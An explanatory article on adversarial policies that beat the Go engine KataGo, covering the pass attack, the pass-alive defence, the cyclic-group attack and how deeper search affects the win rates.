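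The defence removed these easy wins, so the next attacker had to start much earlier, against a victim with a network the same size as its own. This became the cyclic attacker, which lures the engine into forming a group that loops around and joins itself, then surrounds and captures it. Once the attacker could beat defended Latest playing without search, the curriculum kept the victim's network fixed and increased its search. The number of visits doubled at nearly every stage, with a stage at 1,600 between 1,024 and 4,096. This order also saves computing time, because the computation needed for a game rises in proportion to the victim's visits, and the attacker had learned most of its strategy before the games became slow.

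In a 2023 discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a summary of the work for a wider audience, Gleave said the team had begun to doubt that the method would beat the defended victim. They considered cancelling the run but let it continue because they had idle processors. A few days later, the attacker's win rate rose abruptly.

An expert player on the team reviewed games from different points in the training. At first the attacker beat the weakest victim with various capturing tricks and no consistent plan. After about 220 million training steps, it was attacking large groups that were short of liberties, which worked against Latest only when Latest played without search. From about 270 million steps it mostly attacked cyclic groups, but until nearly 500 million it struggled against victims that used search. The reviewer's explanation is that the earlier traps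 were so short that a victim reading a few moves ahead could see the capture coming, and that the attacker later learned to induce the victim's decisive mistake more moves before the capture.

Training an attacker against one victim after another does not produce one that beats them all. By the end of its training, the pass attacker won only about 22% of its games against checkpoint 127, the first victim it had learned to beat. An experienced Go player in the same online discussion saw a related problem in the cyclic attacker's games. Even after reaching a winning position, the attacker often makes mistakes that would let the victim escape. The victim it trained against rarely exploits these mistakes, so training does little to correct them.

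In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) kept the same method, including the 600 visits, but usually started from the finished cyclic attacker instead of random weights and trained it further against a new victim. When they wanted more variety, they started from the earliest checkpoint of that attacker that could beat Latest without search. One run from this checkpoint produced an attack that does not involve cyclic groups, and another produced a new form of the cyclic attack.

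## The pass attack on KataGo

Wang and colleagues' first successful attacker makes KataGo pass too early. KataGo is usually far ahead by human standards at that moment, but it is behind on the official count. The attacker passes in reply, which ends the game, and wins. Wang and colleagues published the attack in November 2022, and Go players immediately objected that it beat the scoring rules rather than KataGo.

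### How the attacker gets ahead

The attacker builds a small territory in one corner and scatters some weak stones across the rest of the board, which it leaves to KataGo. KataGo could easily capture most of these stones, and human players would agree that they are dead, but KataGo passes while they are still on the board. The games last 95 moves on average, compared with 211 for a typical professional game. The attacker wins this way on every board size from 7 by 7 upwards, although on the smaller boards it sometimes plays around the edge instead of in one corner.

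The scattered stones matter because the Tromp-Taylor rules leave dead stones on the board. An empty point that connects to both colours counts for neither player, so a single dead black stone can stop White from scoring a whole region of territory.

In an invented game on the full-size board, the attacker plays Black and komi is 6.5. After the two passes there are 45 black stones and 55 white stones. Black's corner encloses 30 empty points. The other 231 empty points connect to both colours, because 30 dead black stones lie among the white ones.

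| | Black, official count | White, official count | Black, dead stones removed | White, dead stones removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stones | 45 | 55 | 15 | 55 |
| Enclosed empty points | 30 | 0 | 30 | 261 |
| Komi | 0 | 6.5 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Total | 75 | 61.5 | 45 | 322.5 |

Black wins the official count by 13.5 points. If people scored the same board, they would first remove the dead stones, and White would lead by 316 to 45 even before komi.

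The modified rules remove dead stones only from pass-alive territory. A group is pass-alive if it would survive even if its owner passed on every turn. An area is pass-alive territory if all the owner's groups around it are pass-alive and every point in it, with at most one exception, is next to one of them. In self-play, KataGo automatically stops the game once the whole board is settled in this sense.

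KataGo's area in the pass attack does not meet this standard. Gleave explained on Reddit that if White passed indefinitely in one of the published games, Black could surround and capture White's stones. The black stones inside White's area therefore stay on the board. Black's corner is not pass-alive either, but it contains no white stones, so it counts in full. Gleave added that a single white stone in the corner, even a dead one, would have cancelled Black's territory and won White the game. In the invented game, such a stone would reduce Black's score from 75 to 45 and raise White's to 62.5.

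### Results with and without search

The attacker won 1,047 of 1,048 games against Latest playing without search. It had trained for 34 million steps, 0.3% as many as its victim. A person can beat the attacker by playing on instead of passing. FAR AI's *Human games* records two games that Tony Wang, a Go novice, won against it by 314.5 and 253.5 points. The games took 428 and 473 moves, more than four times as many as KataGo's average game against the attacker.

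A small amount of search protects KataGo almost completely. When Latest used 8 visits per move, the attacker's win rate fell to 15% with A-MCTS-S, which takes KataGo's replies directly from its policy head. With A-MCTS-R, which also simulates KataGo's search, the attacker still won 88% of games. At 16 visits even A-MCTS-R won only 8% of games, and from 32 visits the attacker could no longer exploit Latest. Wang and colleagues also gave the A-MCTS-S attacker more visits against Latest with 8 visits, but it won no more often.

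Search helps so much because the trap is only two moves deep. When the search reaches the end of a game, KataGo uses the actual result under the rules instead of the value head's estimate. It therefore only has to examine its own pass and the attacker's pass in reply to find that it loses.

Passes can also mislead the search, and KataGo's developers later changed how it handles them. The release notes for version 1.12.4, *Various bugfixes for search and training*, describe positions that the network badly misjudges but that search would normally correct. If the search tried a pass in such a position, a pass in reply could greatly delay the correction. The developers added what they call a "crude hack" to counter this, and made the search take better account of rule sets that require players to capture dead stones.

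Wang and colleagues at first reported much better results against KataGo with search. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, a 2022 abstract by Wang, Gleave and colleagues for a workshop on machine learning safety, reported a win rate above 50% against KataGo with "enough search to be near-superhuman". An abstract with the same title for a workshop on deep reinforcement learning put it above 80%. The first version of the full paper also reported a win rate above 80%, against Latest with 64 visits.

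David Wu could not reproduce these results, according to a comment in the LessWrong discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*. The comment says Wu found that the attacker provoked bad passes from the network alone, but that these passes stopped with even a tiny amount of search. The commenter had the impression that Wu suspected a bug in the code that plays KataGo against itself. According to their changelog, Wang and colleagues repeated the tests with settings closer to those of real matches for the second version of the paper, at the end of November 2022. The new tests gave the lower win rates above, which replace the earlier ones. Wu's observation was nearly right, although an attacker that models KataGo's search can still win at 8 visits.

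### What KataGo's network expects

To see why KataGo passes, Wang and colleagues examined 250 games against Latest without search. Latest passed and lost in 247 of them, and won the three in which it did not pass. After its last move before the end of each game, its value head put its chance of winning above 99.5%. On average, the network predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by 86.

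The attacker's network evaluated the same games very accurately. At the attacker's second-to-last move, the typical error in its score estimate was about 2 points, compared with about 223 points for KataGo's network (mean squared errors of 3.18 and 49,742). The attacker's network estimated the attacker's chance of winning at 98.6%, close to the true rate of 98.8%. A network much smaller than KataGo's can therefore learn to evaluate these positions if it trains on enough of them.

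FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' page about the attack, describes KataGo's high estimate as right "in a way", since KataGo could capture most of the scattered stones and win decisively if the game continued. The value head in effect predicts the result of play that the policy head then fails to carry out.

Wang and colleagues conjecture that the network gets this wrong because the attacker's games differ so much from self-play. The training rules may contribute, because they let KataGo leave dead stones inside pass-alive territory without losing points, so the network has to learn where that exemption ends. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that the attacker's positions superficially resemble those in which KataGo may safely pass. A white area full of dead black stones looks much the same whether White's surrounding groups are pass-alive or merely safe in practice,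 but the official score can differ by more than 200 points.

### Crude imitations

Because the strategy looks simple, Wang and colleagues wrote four programs to test whether training was necessary. The edge program plays random legal moves in the outermost ring that still has room. The spiral program fills the same rings in counterclockwise order, and the random program plays random legal moves anywhere on the board. The fourth plays mirror Go. Each program passes if KataGo has just passed and passing would win the game.

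The edge program did best of the four, winning 45% of its games when Latest played Black without search. None of them worked well once Latest used 4 visits. They won mostly because of komi, the 6.5 points given to White, and almost never won as Black. This makes sense if neither side has much territory on the official count, since the players have then placed about the same number of stones and komi decides the game. The trained attacker also has its corner, so it wins with either colour, often by more than 50 points.

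KataGo's older networks were even easier to trick. Without search, checkpoint 127 lost every game to both the edge program and the random one. But the trained attacker's skill is partly specific to its victim. Wang and colleagues trained one attacker against checkpoint 127 and another against Latest, and each did better against its own victim than against the other network. This suggests that the strategy involves more than taking a corner and waiting for a pass.

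One of the researchers, a beginner at Go, also tried to copy the attacker by hand. This failed against KataGo in the configuration the team used for its experiments, but the researcher won by 18.5 points against a KataGo bot on the KGS Go server. That bot played without search and had an optional setting switched on that makes KataGo more willing to pass. Wang and colleagues kept this setting off in all their training and tests.

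Players had tricked Go programs into passing before. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS* (2022), a forum thread on the Online Go Server, a former moderator recalled that a cheat had found a way to make a bot pass prematurely a couple of years earlier. The moderator shut down the bot and others like it until the owner fixed the problem. Another player claimed to have used the same trick against Leela Zero more than a year before the paper.

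### The dispute over the rules

The player who started the thread worried that people would use the attack to inflate their ratings. Others soon replied that the attack would not work on the server because every rule set there includes a stage for removing dead stones. One of them dismissed the attack as "just winning on some technicality" and said that the researchers had beaten the rule set, not KataGo.

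Several people on LessWrong made the same objection. One, who plays a lot of Go, argued that KataGo passed because it had correctly identified the attacker's stones as dead and had nothing left to gain. In a game between people, the attacker could not win by insisting that the stones were alive. Under the Chinese rules in KGS's *Supported Rule Sets*, for example, players who disagree about dead stones resume the game and play the position out, and KataGo would then capture the stones.

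Some critics went further and said that KataGo had lost at a different game from the one it had trained for. In xutw21's Reddit thread, the user KellinPelrine suspected that the attack was less on the model than on "the documentation and interpretation/implementation of Tromp-Taylor rules". (Kellin Pelrine is also the name of a Go expert who later became a co-author of the paper.) The user also pointed out that a person could apparently copy the attack easily, and that KataGo's rule settings did not prove it had ever needed to capture dead stones in training.

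Wang and colleagues reply that they used the rules KataGo was trained and configured to use. In *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, one of them explains that KataGo's network receives the rule set as part of its input, and that none of the area-scoring rules KataGo has ever supported would give it the win in the paper's sample games. Those rules ignore dead stones only inside pass-alive territory, and KataGo's area was not pass-alive. Gleave said on Reddit that the team had used KataGo's own code to score the games. The failed attempt to copy the attack by hand also weakens KellinPelrine's argument, because the copy worked only on a bot set to pass more readily.

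The results with search are stronger evidence that KataGo has the right rules. If it were playing for a human-style count, deeper search would confirm that it should pass, but it plays on instead. Its network has failed to learn what the rules imply in these positions. The commenter who plays a lot of Go withdrew the claim that KataGo had trained for a different game after looking up the definition of pass-alive.

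Commenters still disagreed about whether this is a defect. The researcher on LessWrong conceded that the attacker wins through a technicality, but argued that KataGo had trained to avoid it. The policy head learns to imitate the search, so the network should learn to avoid whatever the search avoids. Another commenter replied that the network may hardly ever have seen such positions, and that search exists to catch what the network misses. Training the habit away would use some of the network's capacity on contrived positions, or make KataGo slow to pass and more annoying to play against. According to the same commenter, Wu was untroubled by the attack for similar reasons. ChristianKl, one of the first critics, thought KataGo deserved congratulations for behaving as human players want even where this hurts it under the computer rules.

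A critic on Twitter made a different complaint, writing that the failure of simple self-play to produce unexploitable players was textbook material. The researchers replied that most of the machine learning experts they had spoken to beforehand had expected the attack to fail.

KataGo lost under rules that its own code implements, so the claim that the rules were unfamiliar to it is wrong. Its network estimated that it was almost certain to win just before it lost. But the critics are right that the attack reveals little about how well KataGo evaluates fights or whether stones are alive or dead, since it had a winning position by human standards. The attack exposes a real flaw in the network when it plays without search, but has very little practical consequence for people who use the complete engine, because it stops working at 32 visits, far fewer than they normally use.

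### The pass-alive defence

Wang and colleagues next stopped KataGo from passing early, partly to confirm that the early passes caused its losses. They changed KataGo's code to set the probability of passing to zero after each search unless KataGo has no legal move outside its own pass-alive territory. An existing function in KataGo finds that territory using an algorithm that David Benson published in 1976. With this rule, KataGo passes only when none of its moves could improve the result.

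With the defence in place, the attacker lost every game, 1,600 in one test and 1,000 in another, so its earlier wins had depended entirely on the early pass. The defence weakens KataGo only slightly in ordinary play. Defended Latest won 456 of 1,000 games against Latest when both played without search, and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits. Wang and colleagues call this roughly equal strength, although the shortfall is larger than chance would usually produce.

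The defence makes KataGo tedious to play against, because the program plays on long after the game is decided. The average game against the pass attacker grew from 95 moves to 421. Wang and colleagues also point out that the defence relies on hard-coded knowledge of Go. Programmers can write such a defence only when they already understand the flaw and have an algorithm that detects it.

The rule also depends on an extra move doing no harm. Under area scoring this is nearly always true, since a player who fills a point of their own territory loses the point and gains a stone. The exception is a seki, where neither side can move first without losing stones. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a position where Black is ahead and has the next move. Black's large group along the top is safe, and so are White's two large groups. In the bottom-left corner, groups of both colours share two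 empty points, and a player who fills one lets the opponent fill the other and capture.

Black should pass. Latest with 128 visits does so and wins by 8.5 points. Defended Latest with the same number of visits cannot pass, because the two points are legal moves outside its pass-alive territory. It plays on one of them, and White plays on the other, captures the black stones and wins by 25.5 points. The attacker trained from an early KataGo checkpoint learned to exploit this weakness. The cyclic attacker was trained against the same defence, but its attack also works on KataGo without it.

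## The cyclic attack on KataGo

The pass-alive defence stopped the pass attacker from winning any games, so Wang and colleagues trained a new attacker against victims that had the defence from the start. These victims never end a game early, so an attacker can beat them only by finishing with more of the board. The new attacker does this by capturing one very large group, usually late in a game that KataGo has been winning easily. The attack is called cyclic because the stones of that group form a closed loop.

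Go players' objection to the pass attack does not apply to the cyclic attack. Captured stones leave the board under every rule set, so a human referee would also award these games to the attacker. The attack also keeps working when KataGo examines thousands of positions before each move. The researchers did not design it, and they learned that engines have trouble with looped groups only after training the attacker.

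### Three layers of stones

When the attack is nearly complete, the board has three layers of stones around one spot. A small group of the attacker's stones, which looks dead, is in the middle. KataGo's stones form the loop around this group. A ring of the attacker's stones surrounds the loop and cuts it off from the rest of KataGo's position.

According to FAR AI, the attacker first forms the inside group, KataGo surrounds it, and the attacker then surrounds KataGo's stones. The first two steps look like a success for KataGo, since surrounding a weak group is normally good play. If KataGo captures the inside group, its stones gain plenty of room for eyes. Until then, KataGo's loop may have fewer than two eyes, and once the outer ring closes, the loop and the inside group are in a capturing race.

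The attacker often builds the outer ring from stones that also look dead. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay that explains the attack to human players, recommends starting the encirclement from dead stones in territory the engine strongly controls. The inside group only has to keep KataGo's loop from breaking out, and does not have to live. The essay warns that the race may look hopeless to anyone who counts it, but recommends taking liberties anyway, because the engine will play small, slack moves elsewhere instead of fighting for its group.

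An invented example shows how that can reverse a race. The loop has eight liberties, the inside group has five, they share none, and it is the attacker's turn. The attacker needs eight moves to capture the loop, and KataGo gets seven turns before the eighth. KataGo needs five of those turns to capture the inside group, so it can play elsewhere twice and still win the race, but if it does so a third time, it loses the loop.

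The timing of those three wasted turns affects how hard the trap is to spot. If KataGo wastes its first three turns, the third is the fatal mistake, and the capture comes nine moves later. If it first fills four of the inside group's liberties and then wastes three turns, the third wasted turn is its last chance to save itself, and the capture comes on the next move. Wang and colleagues define moves-to-capture as the number of moves from the victim's last chance to win until the group comes off the board. A search easily finds a capture one move away, but it may not reach one nine moves away if the network directs it elsewhere.

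Capturing such a group nearly always decides the game. Under area scoring, a player loses a point for each stone captured and the opponent usually gains one, so each stone is worth about two points. *Cyclic attack*, a page of sample games on the project's website, includes one in which the attacker captured 56 stones from defended Latest, lost 3 of its own and won by 108.5 points. At two points each, the 56 stones were worth 112 points, more than the winning margin. The attacker still has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to put it ahead.

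### One game, move by move

Kellin Pelrine, the expert player on the team, analysed a typical game in detail. The victim, defended Latest with 1,600 visits, played Black. The attacker played White with 600 visits, using a network trained for 498 million steps, slightly fewer than the final version.

White's first moves are unusual and weak. By move 9, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 90%. Pelrine considers this reasonable, since a human in a high-level match would also have a large advantage as Black.

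At move 20, White starts a tactic that appears consistently in the attacker's games. It builds a small group, which Pelrine calls a dead "square 4", in one quarter of the board. Go players normally use this name for a group whose only inner space is a two-by-two block of points. Such a group is dead because its owner cannot divide the block into two eyes, even by playing first. Black surrounds White's group and has no apparent reason to play more moves to capture it.

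Elsewhere, White plays mostly on the second and third lines from the edge. Stones this low take little territory, and Black gains influence over the whole centre. Pelrine suspects that this helps White later, because Black is so strong in the centre that KataGo will leave many of White's moves there unanswered.

From move 74, White uses its "dead" stones to surround Black's stones in the top left over more than a hundred moves. Black's group there has closed into a loop and is not connected to the rest of Black's stones. KataGo could still rescue the group at any point in this phase, and would then win by a huge margin.

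KataGo's last chance to save the group comes at move 189. Wang and colleagues' text at one point attributes this move to the attacker, but KataGo is Black, which plays the odd-numbered moves, and according to their caption it could have saved the group by playing elsewhere. Pelrine found several simple moves that would have worked, and thinks even someone who had played for only a few months might find one. KataGo played none of them, and after move 189 the group cannot escape.

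The game continues for another 109 moves, but by then no player could recover as Black. According to *Game analysis*, White wins by 83.5 points after 298 moves. If every point belongs to one side at the end, as is usual in games against the defended victim, White has 219 points before komi and Black has 142.

KataGo's win estimates do not always collapse in a single step. In a second game from the same page, the final attacker, as Black, captures the group of undefended Latest at move 273. Latest uses 4,096 visits, and its estimate of its own chance of winning jumps back and forth:

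| Move | KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | below 1% |
| 254 | above 99% |
| 266 | below 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | below 1% |

The attacker wins this game by 140.5 points. The table suggests that KataGo's search found the danger at move 250 and then missed it twice. Wang and colleagues saw similar swings in another game during a ko fight. More often, KataGo's estimate stays above 99% for most of the game and then drops suddenly, in many cases just one move before the capture. The attacker's own estimates change more slowly and are less confident.

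### Win rates up to 4,096 visits

Wang and colleagues tested two versions of the cyclic attacker. The earlier one trained for 498 million steps against victims with up to 256 visits. The final one trained for 545 million steps, and its curriculum continued to victims with up to 131,072 visits. Both attackers used 600 visits per move in these tests.

| Attacker | Victim | Victim's visits | Games won |
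|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Defended Latest | No search | 547 of 548 (99.8%) |
| Earlier version | Latest | No search | 500 of 500 (100%) |
| Earlier version | Defended Latest | 2,048 | 398 of 548 (72.6%) |
| Earlier version | Latest | 2,048 | 388 of 500 (77.6%) |
| Final version | Defended Latest | No search | 1,048 of 1,048 (100%) |
| Final version | Defended Latest | 4,096 | 1,007 of 1,052 (95.7%) |
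| Final version | Latest | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 (97.3%) |

The final version of the attacker had only about 9% more training steps than the earlier one, but its win rate was much higher, even though its victims searched twice as deeply. The extra steps were mostly against victims with a lot of search, so the attacker got practice against the opponents that the earlier version had difficulty beating. The final version also beat victims with a million visits or more, but less often.

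The wins against defended Latest cannot be explained by the victim passing too early, as undefended Latest did against the pass attacker. The defence can create weaknesses of its own, such as the losses in seki, but these cannot explain the wins against undefended Latest. Wang and colleagues had to add a second restriction, forbidding the defended victim to play inside its own pass-alive territory, because KataGo might otherwise have filled in its own liberties there and eventually lost the territory.

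The cyclic attacker had trained only against defended victims, but there is no sign that it relied on a flaw in the defence. If it had, its win rate would have fallen when Wang and colleagues switched the defence off. Both versions of the attacker won slightly more often against undefended Latest, though the differences are small enough that chance could explain them.

The final attacker also won 50 of 50 games against a larger network it had not trained against. This was KataGo's strongest 60-block network of mid-December 2022, the last one before KataGo's developers added looped groups to the training data. The attack therefore does not depend on the exact weights of Latest, although the larger network played with only 200 visits, far fewer than the 4,096 used in the earlier matches.

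More search makes KataGo harder to beat, but part of this effect comes from the attacker's simplified model of KataGo, which leaves out its search. When Wang and colleagues ran the attacker's earlier version with A-MCTS-R, which models that search, and gave it 200 visits, it won all 90 games against defended Latest at each setting tested up to 128 visits. They did not test a full simulation against deeper search because it required too much computation.

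The attacker needs little search. The final version did best with 128 to 600 visits per move. The earlier version won 72% to 79.6% of its games against defended Latest at 2,048 visits, depending on how many visits the attacker used. More visits seemed to help it moderately, but Wang and colleagues played only about 64 games for most visit counts, too few to be sure of a difference of that size. The benefit of extra visits is probably limited partly because they cannot correct the attacker's model of its victim.

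All these results concern networks from 2022. KataGo's later networks have trained on looped positions, and FAR AI reports that one from May 2023 beat the original attacker in 1,882 of 2,000 games, even without search. Further training of the attacker has restored the attack against newer networks. An attacker that Tseng and colleagues trained to beat a network from May 2024 also captures a looped group, but a larger and more oblong one than in the original attack.

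### How the strategy developed

The attacker did not use loops at first. To trace its development, Pelrine sampled games at roughly every tenth of the training, five against each of four victims. The victims were the defended versions of checkpoint 39, checkpoint 127 and Latest, all playing without search, and defended Latest playing with 4,096 visits. Whenever the attacker won, it did so through a key capture that the victim had misjudged. Pelrine found no game in which the victim lost merely by playing too cautiously.

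The early captures followed no plan that a person could identify. The attacker soon beat checkpoint 39 regularly but improved only slowly against the others. Its traps were short, and many relied on simple errors in counting a group's liberties. Pelrine concludes that KataGo's early networks have serious trouble counting liberties in many kinds of positions when they play without search.

*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* reports that after about 200 million steps, the attacker was winning more than 95% of its games against KataGo without search. By about 220 million steps, it was using a consistent method. It led the victim to build a large group with few liberties, and surrounded that group with ko fights and single stones in atari. The group sometimes formed a loop, but more often did not.

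The victim's decisive mistake was often to connect two large groups that the attacker might have separated. The connecting move looked safe, but it filled one of the combined group's last two liberties. The attacker then filled the other and captured the whole group.

In one sample game from this period, Defended Latest, playing Black, needed to give up some stones at the bottom to make its main group safe. It played a different move, which left its entire right side open to capture on White's next turn. White first exchanged a few moves with Black on the left. Black could still have escaped during that exchange but did not, and White then captured the whole right side.

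With this method, the attacker had to give up most of the board to get the victim to build such a large group. It also left many of its own stones in atari, and the victim could accidentally save its group by capturing one of them. The attacker's results against checkpoint 39 began to fall at this stage, although that network was by far the weakest of the three. Pelrine attributes this to checkpoint 39 playing many more defensive moves when it was far ahead. Human beginners do the same when they cannot tell whether a group needs defending. Most of these moves are unnecessary, but a few happen to prevent a large loss.

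The attacker still won some games against checkpoint 39, so the network had probably not learned to recognise the trap. The stronger networks made fewer unnecessary defensive moves, which is good play against ordinary opponents but left them more exposed to this attacker.

From about 270 million steps, the attacker mostly targeted loops. Its first looped traps worked poorly against victims that used search. Many still included the kos and stones in atari from the previous method, even where they no longer helped, and the victim's fatal mistake often came just before the capture. Pelrine found that successful attacks on defended Latest with 4,096 visits seemed to need at least three moves between the mistake and the capture. Towards the end of training, the attacker regularly produced such positions.

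The order of events suggests that the final strategy uses loops because they work even when KataGo searches. Large groups with few liberties were enough to beat KataGo's network without search, but a short search exposed the danger. In a looped group, KataGo can misjudge the danger while the capture is still several moves away, which gives the attacker time to make the capture unavoidable. No experiment tested this explanation directly, for example by training against victims without search for the same number of steps and checking whether loops still appeared.

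### Why some attacks fail

Pelrine also reviewed ten games that the attacker lost to defended Latest with 1,600 visits. In all ten, the attacker had set up a looped group or one a single stone short of a loop. The network probably treats an almost complete loop like a complete one. The attacks therefore failed later, during the encirclement or the capture.

In four of the ten games, the attacker could have captured the loop immediately, or on its next turn with correct play. In one of these games, a single move would have captured the loop and given the attacker a decisive lead, but it played elsewhere, and KataGo saved its stones and won.

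Some of these misses happen because the attacker models KataGo as playing without search, so it predicts that the group will stay undefended for another turn. When Wang and colleagues switched the attacker to A-MCTS-R, it chose the capture in such positions. Other possible causes they mention are that the attacker may itself misjudge looped groups somewhat, and that it is a weak Go player that makes many ordinary mistakes.

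A later check supports the first explanation. Pelrine examined nine games that the final attacker lost to a victim with a million visits and found that the attacker had held a winning position in five of them. A-MCTS-R found the winning move in all five. Simulating 10 of the victim's visits was enough in two, while the hardest needed 100,000. The five positions were chosen because the ordinary search had failed in them, so they do not show how many more games the attacker would win overall.

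Wang and colleagues therefore tried A-MCTS-R in complete games too. They used a version of the attacker trained for 503 million steps, with 128 visits per move, against a victim with 8,192 visits. The attacker's win rate tended to rise as it simulated more of the victim's search, even when it simulated only a small part. The rise was uneven, probably because each setting had only 48 games.

In the other six of the ten losses, the attacker never had a clear chance to capture the group. KataGo broke through the outer ring, either by capturing some of the surrounding stones or by connecting the loop to another of its groups. Its search may have detected the danger. However, most of these moves also made sense as tidying-up by a player far ahead, so KataGo may have saved the group without detecting the danger.

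When the attack fails, the attacker loses heavily because it has given away much of the board. *Cyclic attack* lists two losses to defended Latest with 4,096 visits, by 155.5 and 231.5 points. In the second, the attacker finished with about 68 of the board's 361 points.

### Smaller boards

Wang and colleagues tested the attacker on every board size from 7 by 7 to 19 by 19, giving it 600 visits and its opponent, Latest, 8,192. The attacker won games only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger, the same sizes on which it sets up a loop.

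Lack of practice does not explain this limit well. Boards of 9 by 9 and 12 by 12 each made up 4% of the attacker's training games, but of these two sizes it wins only on 12 by 12. A typing error swapped the komi for 8 by 8 and 9 by 9 boards during training, which may have affected what the attacker learned on those sizes. The attack also fails on 10 by 10 and 11 by 11 boards, which the error did not affect.

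A simpler explanation is that the three layers of stones take up too much room. If they are packed tightly away from the edge of the board, with no room for extra liberties, an inside group around a two-by-two space is at least four points across, the loop around it six, and the outer ring eight. The edge can replace part of the outer ring, but the attacker also needs territory elsewhere, and there must be enough other places to play that KataGo leaves the loop undefended.

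## The cyclic attack against deep search

KataGo with 4,096 visits per move plays far better than any person, but those visits take only a second or two on a good home computer. If the engine loses because it doesn't read far enough ahead, its user could give it a minute or an hour per move. Wang and colleagues tested how much extra time helps against the final version of the cyclic attacker.

### A million visits and more

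The attacker kept its usual 600 visits and still predicted KataGo's replies as if KataGo didn't search. Its opponent was Latest without the passing defence.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games the attacker won | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% | 96–98% |
| 1 million | 41 of 50 | 82% | 69–91% |
| 10 million | 36 of 50 | 72% | 58–84% |

More search clearly helped KataGo, but it still lost most of its games. Fifty games are too few to tell whether going from one million to ten million visits made any difference. An appendix to the paper gives the attack's win rate at ten million visits as 76.7% and doesn't explain the discrepancy. The discrepancy is small compared with the width of the interval.

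At the highest setting, KataGo made more than 16,000 visits for each one the attacker made, and 76 times as many as any victim the attacker had trained against. To finish the games in a reasonable time, Wang and colleagues split KataGo's search over 10 threads at a million visits and 1,024 at ten million. For a given number of visits, more threads tend to make an engine weaker, so KataGo might have done somewhat better with ten million visits in a single thread.

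The games at ten million visits look much like those at 4,096. FAR AI published eight of the ten-million-visit games, of which the attacker won six by between 89.5 and 167.5 points and lost two by 127.5 and 282.5 points.

### What ten million visits take

Wang and colleagues say that ten million visits take more than an hour per move, even on high-end consumer hardware. Newer hardware is faster. In the Online Go Server forum thread *KataGo speeds of different hardwares*, a user reports about 6,500 visits per second with a newer 18-block network on an RTX 4070, a gaming graphics card. At that speed, ten million visits would take about 26 minutes, and KataGo's half of a 350-move game would take about three days.

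Engines have beaten the best human players with far less search. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) report in *ELF OpenGo* that their engine won all 20 games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. It used about 80,000 visits and 50 seconds per move, while the professionals had no time limit. When DeepMind tested AlphaZero against its predecessor AlphaGo Zero, each program had a minute per move, which Wang and colleagues convert to 960,000 visits.

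Tournaments between programs, which often run on much larger machines, are the exception. Wang and colleagues describe a billion visits as around 100 times what such tournaments typically use, which implies that ten million is about normal there. The attacker therefore wins most of its games even against roughly the deepest search that Go engines use in competition.

### Why search should help, and why it often doesn't

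An engine with unlimited search would never blunder, because it would follow every line to the end of the game, where the rules determine the result and the value head's estimate no longer matters. In ordinary play, more search helps long before that point. Tian and colleagues found that doubling their final network's search still added about 200 Elo points, enough to win about three games in four against the same engine with half the search. Going from 4,096 visits to ten million takes more than eleven doublings.

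Search works this well because most of the network's errors are short-lived. A bad move may look good at first, but a few moves later the damage is visible on the board, and the value head's estimates fall, lowering the average for that move. The error about cyclic groups lasts much longer. In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, David Wu writes that the network consistently misjudges these positions while the loop is intact, and that editing the board to break the loop often removes the misjudgment. A line of play that leads to the capture usually leaves the loop intact until the end, so the value head can be wrong about nearly every position on the way.

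An invented example shows what this does to the averages. Suppose the value head gives KataGo a 99% chance of winning in every position before the capture and 1% in every position after it. Below a losing move, the search has examined 10,000 positions, and 100 of them come after the capture. The average for the move is

$$\frac{9{,}900 \cdot 0.99 + 100 \cdot 0.01}{10{,}000} \approx 0.98 .$$

The search still rates the losing move as excellent, even after reaching the capture 100 times. On the attacker's turns, it now favours the line that leads to the capture. On KataGo's turns, it switches to another reply, which also starts at about 99%, and has to find the capture again after that reply. It may have to refute many useless replies this way before it stops favouring the losing move.

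The search also has trouble reaching the capture. The policy head gives the attacker's encircling moves low probabilities because they look pointless. Suppose each has a probability of 1%, and the network evaluates the capture correctly only when it is one move away. While the value estimates for all the moves are equal, the search divides its visits roughly in proportion to their probabilities. It will then play one encircling move in 1% of its walks, two in a row in one walk out of 10,000, and four in a row in one out of 100 million. In this example, the attacker multiplies the search KataGo needs by 100 each time it prepares the trap one exchange earlier.

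Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) described a related failure in chess in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*. They studied an older form of Monte Carlo tree search, without a neural network, that missed "shallow traps", positions where a player can lose within a few moves, and spent much of its time on far deeper lines. They found such traps surprisingly often in chess, even in grandmasters' games, but considered them unlikely in Go. That may be true of ordinary games, but the cyclic attacker creates traps in nearly every game.

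Self-play does little to correct the problem, because it uses the same kind of search. *Search-contempt* (2025), which proposes a different search rule for training chess engines, gives an example of a position that the network misjudges and standard AlphaZero-style search doesn't visit. Such positions are therefore missing from the training games.

### Ten last chances

The falling win rates don't prove that search improves KataGo's judgment. Wang and colleagues name three other possible causes:

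- The attacker predicts KataGo's moves as if it didn't search, so its predictions get worse as KataGo searches more.
- A victim that searches much more than those in training may behave in ways the attacker has never encountered.
- Deeper search might make KataGo less inclined to form loops in the first place. They compare this to a person who hates mushrooms and is therefore less likely to eat a poisonous one, however poor their judgment of mushrooms.

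To separate judgment from these effects, they gave KataGo fixed positions. The positions came from ten games that defended Latest, using 1,600 visits, had lost to the earlier version of the attacker. In each game, Pelrine found the last position from which KataGo could still have won. Pelrine chose positions with clear winning and losing moves, because in many others KataGo can play a strong threat that only postpones the decision. KataGo then searched each position again with more visits. The table counts the moves it ranked first.

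| Visits | Winning move | Inconclusive move | Losing move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

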